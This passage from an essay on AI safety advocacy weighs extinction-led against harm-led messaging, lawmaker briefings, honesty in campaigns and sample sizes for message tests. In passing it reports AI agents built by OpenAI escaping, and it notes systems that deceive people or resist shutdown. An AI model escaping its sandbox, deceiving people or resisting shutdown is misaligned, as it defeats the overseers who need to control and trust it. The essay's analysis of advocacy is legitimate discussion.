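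The LessWrong essay that argued against opening with extinction takes a similar position and cites California as a precedent. In 2025 the state passed a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, a wider law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But this doesn't show that concern about children led to the wider law, which was the successor to an earlier bill about catastrophic risks, SB 1047. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, almost a year before Adam Raine's death made the news, but the governor vetoed it.

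Some campaigners would build a coalition around everyday harms without hiding their concern about extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, recommends taking "side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls jobs, surveillance and data centres the "symptoms" and sees the underlying problem as a group of investors and executives who answer to nobody.

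The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a coalition would become an "omnicause" and drop the issue of extinction once legislators started to bargain. He also thinks that AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. These risks are serious, but vague support achieves little if nobody acts on it.

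Others would leave superintelligence out altogether. Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, wants political organisers to reject the AI companies' terms of debate and campaign against concentrated corporate wealth and power. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to respond to bad scientific news by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves by filling public debate with future risks. This is a fair criticism of warnings that come with no demand, but it is much less convincing when applied to people who want to ban the companies' main project.

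### Saying "extinction" plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out in 2024 to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for raising the subject directly. People notice when a speaker is hiding the real concern. Officials respond better to a frank conversation about superintelligence than to one about deepfakes. Rules against deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may not be time to spend years leading the public from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

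Most of the evidence that officials respond well comes from Soares's own meetings. At one dinner, guests who were worried about AI mentioned only limited dangers, such as terrorists using it. An elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, and thought it could start within three years.

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals whom Soares and Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly and one gave it qualified praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. Some legislators seem to have the same gap between concern and action as the public.

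Soares also describes a disagreement about SB 1047, which by his account more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to demand much stronger rules. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because people who believed everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that each of them took the veto as confirming his own view, so the episode doesn't show who was right.

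ControlAI has the better record. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the staffers and MPs who saw the draft statement all predicted that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 did. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the originator of ControlAI's plan, argues that persuasion is the easiest step because people naturally care about staying alive once someone tells them about the danger.

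The statement is easier to sign than that account implies. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a priority, which a signatory can accept as true without agreeing with them. The statement then asks for "binding regulation", which could mean many things. A critic who replied to the *Spectre* essay looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found only one speaking about superintelligence. García Martínez also says that signatures came more easily after the first 40 or 50, when supporters began to introduce their colleagues, so the later signatures were partly due to the names already on the list.

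ControlAI doesn't rely on the harm alone either. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier. The most successful users of the extinction message have therefore added next steps, one of the parts missing from the harm-led message above.

### Does concern carry over?

The plan to start close to home works only if people angry about a data centre or a lost job go on to support rules for the most advanced AI. Several commentators think this has begun. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats land disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) calls data centres a "stand-in" for anger about AI, partly because few opponents live near one. The Axios article draws on a poll by Milltown Partners,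 which advises leading AI labs.

Opponents who live far from a data centre may still be thinking about water rather than AI. When Gallup asked opponents in April for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. Some may have given a reason that sounds respectable when they dislike data centres for other reasons. But Annenberg's two surveys suggest that people can turn against data centres without becoming more worried about AI.

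The opposition may not even be a single movement. Spotlight PA (2026) describes it as a series of distinct fights.

Travis M. found that people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others, but they may have been worried about all of them from the start. Researchers could test whether concern about one harm carries over to another by inviting a random half of participants to sign a petition about data centres, then offering everyone a petition about the most advanced models. If concern carries over, the invited half should be more likely to sign the second petition. They might instead be less likely to sign it, because they feel they have already done enough.

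Even if people's concern carried over to larger dangers, the remedies might not. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by chatbot suicides would also help against those dangers, and Soares accepts some overlap. But an inspector who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm needs different skills from one who checks whether an agent can break out of its sandbox. And a law about children's products may not apply to a system that a company runs only on its own premises. Remedies for job losses overlap even less, since a government could pay for retraining and tax automation without restricting any model.

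Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, thinks the backlash against data centres is a chance to get many more people thinking about the subject, but doubts that the backlash alone will do much for safety. That seems about right on the present evidence. Someone still has to raise the subject with these people, and nobody has measured how many then engage with it.

### Is it true, and is it fair?

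Masley has spent a lot of time correcting misconceptions about the environmental impact of data centres, and people ask why he won't let them stand for the sake of AI safety. Correcting them does make campaigning harder, because environmental harm moved people most in the British trial. But a campaigner who repeats a false figure about water makes it easy for the industry to discredit everything else she says, and she also deceives the people she wants to help.

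A message can be accurate and still misrepresent why the campaigner cares. Before it concentrated on extinction, ControlAI ran a campaign about deepfakes. One reader of the *Spectre* essay called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. The essay's author denied that the campaign was misleading. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and later discovers that its organisers mostly care about superintelligence might feel used. The organisers could avoid this by telling her their main concern in one sentence at the start.

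Sincerity isn't enough either. Soares clearly believes his claim that "everyone dies" if companies build superintelligence. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general whose praise for the book Soares quotes, was sceptical that the current path leads to extinction. A campaigner who isn't certain should say that extinction is possible and how likely she thinks it is, even if that's less memorable.

Fear can help people judge a danger, since someone who feels nothing about a real threat has probably not understood it. It becomes manipulative when the campaigner relies on people overestimating the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending this. They explain that a story like Adam Raine's makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, but then recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner can tell the story and also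 say how common such cases are, if that is known.

People at MIRI disagree about appeals to emotion. *Communications in Hard Mode*, an essay by a staff member, suggests that empathy can help people face a painful fear, find that they can bear it, and get to work. It also acknowledges the worry that an emotional writer will not seem impartial. A reader's comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* supports bluntness on the grounds that a speaker who simply states a belief leaves the listener free to disagree, whereas one who begins "we can all agree" does not.

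Blaming one party is harder when responsibility is shared. OpenAI built the agents that escaped, but its competitors were racing it, and legislators could have set stricter rules. According to SecurityWeek, law professor Spencer Overton told American lawmakers that voters look to them for protection, "not for companies". A message can still fairly name OpenAI if it sticks to what the company did. It would be unfair to suggest that OpenAI intended the escape, or that no other company could have had the same accident.

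OpenAI itself also disclosed the escape. If campaigners punish the company that admits to an accident, its rivals have a reason to keep quiet about theirs. Demanding a rule that every company report such incidents would address this, and would shift the focus from blaming one company to regulating the whole industry.

Naming people can put them in danger. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk and was reportedly carrying the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Many people online cheered it. Transformer argues that a broad political movement would give such anger a safer outlet, and notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced similar violence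 against oil executives. One case can't show whether fear of extinction or hatred of executives is the greater danger, but a message that combines "they will kill your children" with a man's name risks stirring up both. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he called burning down the labs the "proper reaction". He later said he regretted the language.

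This can also harm peaceful campaigners. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a police report that listed both vandalism and "more disruptive First Amendment activity" over data centres as things to watch for. The columnist struggled to find many examples of actual destruction.

Blame can also make the issue partisan. Spotlight PA suggests that the parties may not have taken sides on data centres yet. A campaign against billionaires may appeal more to the left, and one about China more to the right. García Martínez advises against sending each group the message it prefers, because people talk to each other and lose trust in anyone who tells different groups different things. Among the politicians she briefed, party mattered less than personal background, such as having studied computer science or having a child who works in technology.

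### Can campaigners say that humans control AI?

FrameWorks recommends explaining that people are involved in AI at every stage, which may make readers feel they can influence it. But anyone who thinks companies could lose control of their systems would be denying that danger if they said humans control AI. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a system to deceive people or resist being shut down. They had presumably assumed that somebody was in control, which would have been less alarming than the truth.

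"Humans control AI" can mean that humans decide whether to build a system, or that they can make it do what they want once it is built. The first claim is true of today's companies, and voters need to believe it to think a law could help. Experts disagree about the second. A campaigner could therefore write, "Nobody is sure they can control these systems, but people decide whether to build them." This also counters the claim that AI is inevitable, without telling people they are safe. No experiment seems to have tested whether this message gives readers as much confidence as "Humans control AI" does.

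### Whom is the message for?

The retired teacher, the software engineer and the shopkeeper from the earlier example would each need a different part of the message. The shopkeeper doesn't think the danger is real, so telling him who is to blame and which bill to support probably wouldn't persuade him. A campaigner should start with the harm, preferably something that has already happened. The engineer is already worried and needs a remedy that he thinks would work. A more frightening opening might make him stop reading. The teacher is ready to write and mainly needs an address and a date.

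Legislators can listen for half an hour, and some raise the subject themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that the discussion at a congressional roundtable in April 2026 turned to existential risk, though members also worried about pornographic deepfakes and civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots. A campaigner at such a meeting who wants a ban on superintelligence has good reason to say so plainly, since a member who agrees to a milder measure may not support the ban later.

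With the general public, the best opening depends more on the campaign's goal. A campaign that needs a million signatures has to open with something most people will accept, so naming an everyday harm and a company looks safer. One that needs a few hundred committed organisers might do better to open with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two audiences, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". The Urbanites use AI keenly, fear for their jobs and protest more than average, while the Guardians vote, sign petitions and worry about society more than about themselves. But they identified these groups from a survey of attitudes and don't report how either one responded to different messages, so it is only a guess that both would respond best to everyday harms.

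MIRI doesn't know how well its own approach works. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had found the book valuable, but that it "remains to be seen" how much would come of this. MIRI also hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

### How large would a test have to be?

Suppose that person wants to know whether naming the responsible company gets more people to sign a petition. About 25% sign after reading the ordinary message, and a rise to 30% would be worth having. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is real. These two choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the size of each group:

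(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. She needs about 1,250 people per group, or 2,500 in all. With 225 per group, as in the FrameWorks survey, she could reliably detect only a rise of about 12 points or more.

A researcher needs far more people to test whether naming an antagonist and offering a remedy work better together than their separate effects would suggest. She needs four groups, whose messages contain neither, only the antagonist, only the remedy, or both. Suppose 25% sign with neither and 30% with either one alone. If the effects added up, 35% would sign with both, so if 40% do, the combination is worth an extra 5 points. To detect that extra, she has to compare two differences, each with its own random error, which takes about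 2,660 people per group, or roughly 10,600 in total. If the extra is only 2.5 points, she needs about 42,000 in total.

These figures also assume that a quarter of people sign to begin with. If only 3% do, as in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, detecting the same proportional rise, to 3.6%, takes about 14,000 people per group even for the simple comparison. A large sample also can't solve the problem of testing only one pair of messages, since one may just be better written than the other. The researcher would need to use several events and have several people write about each.
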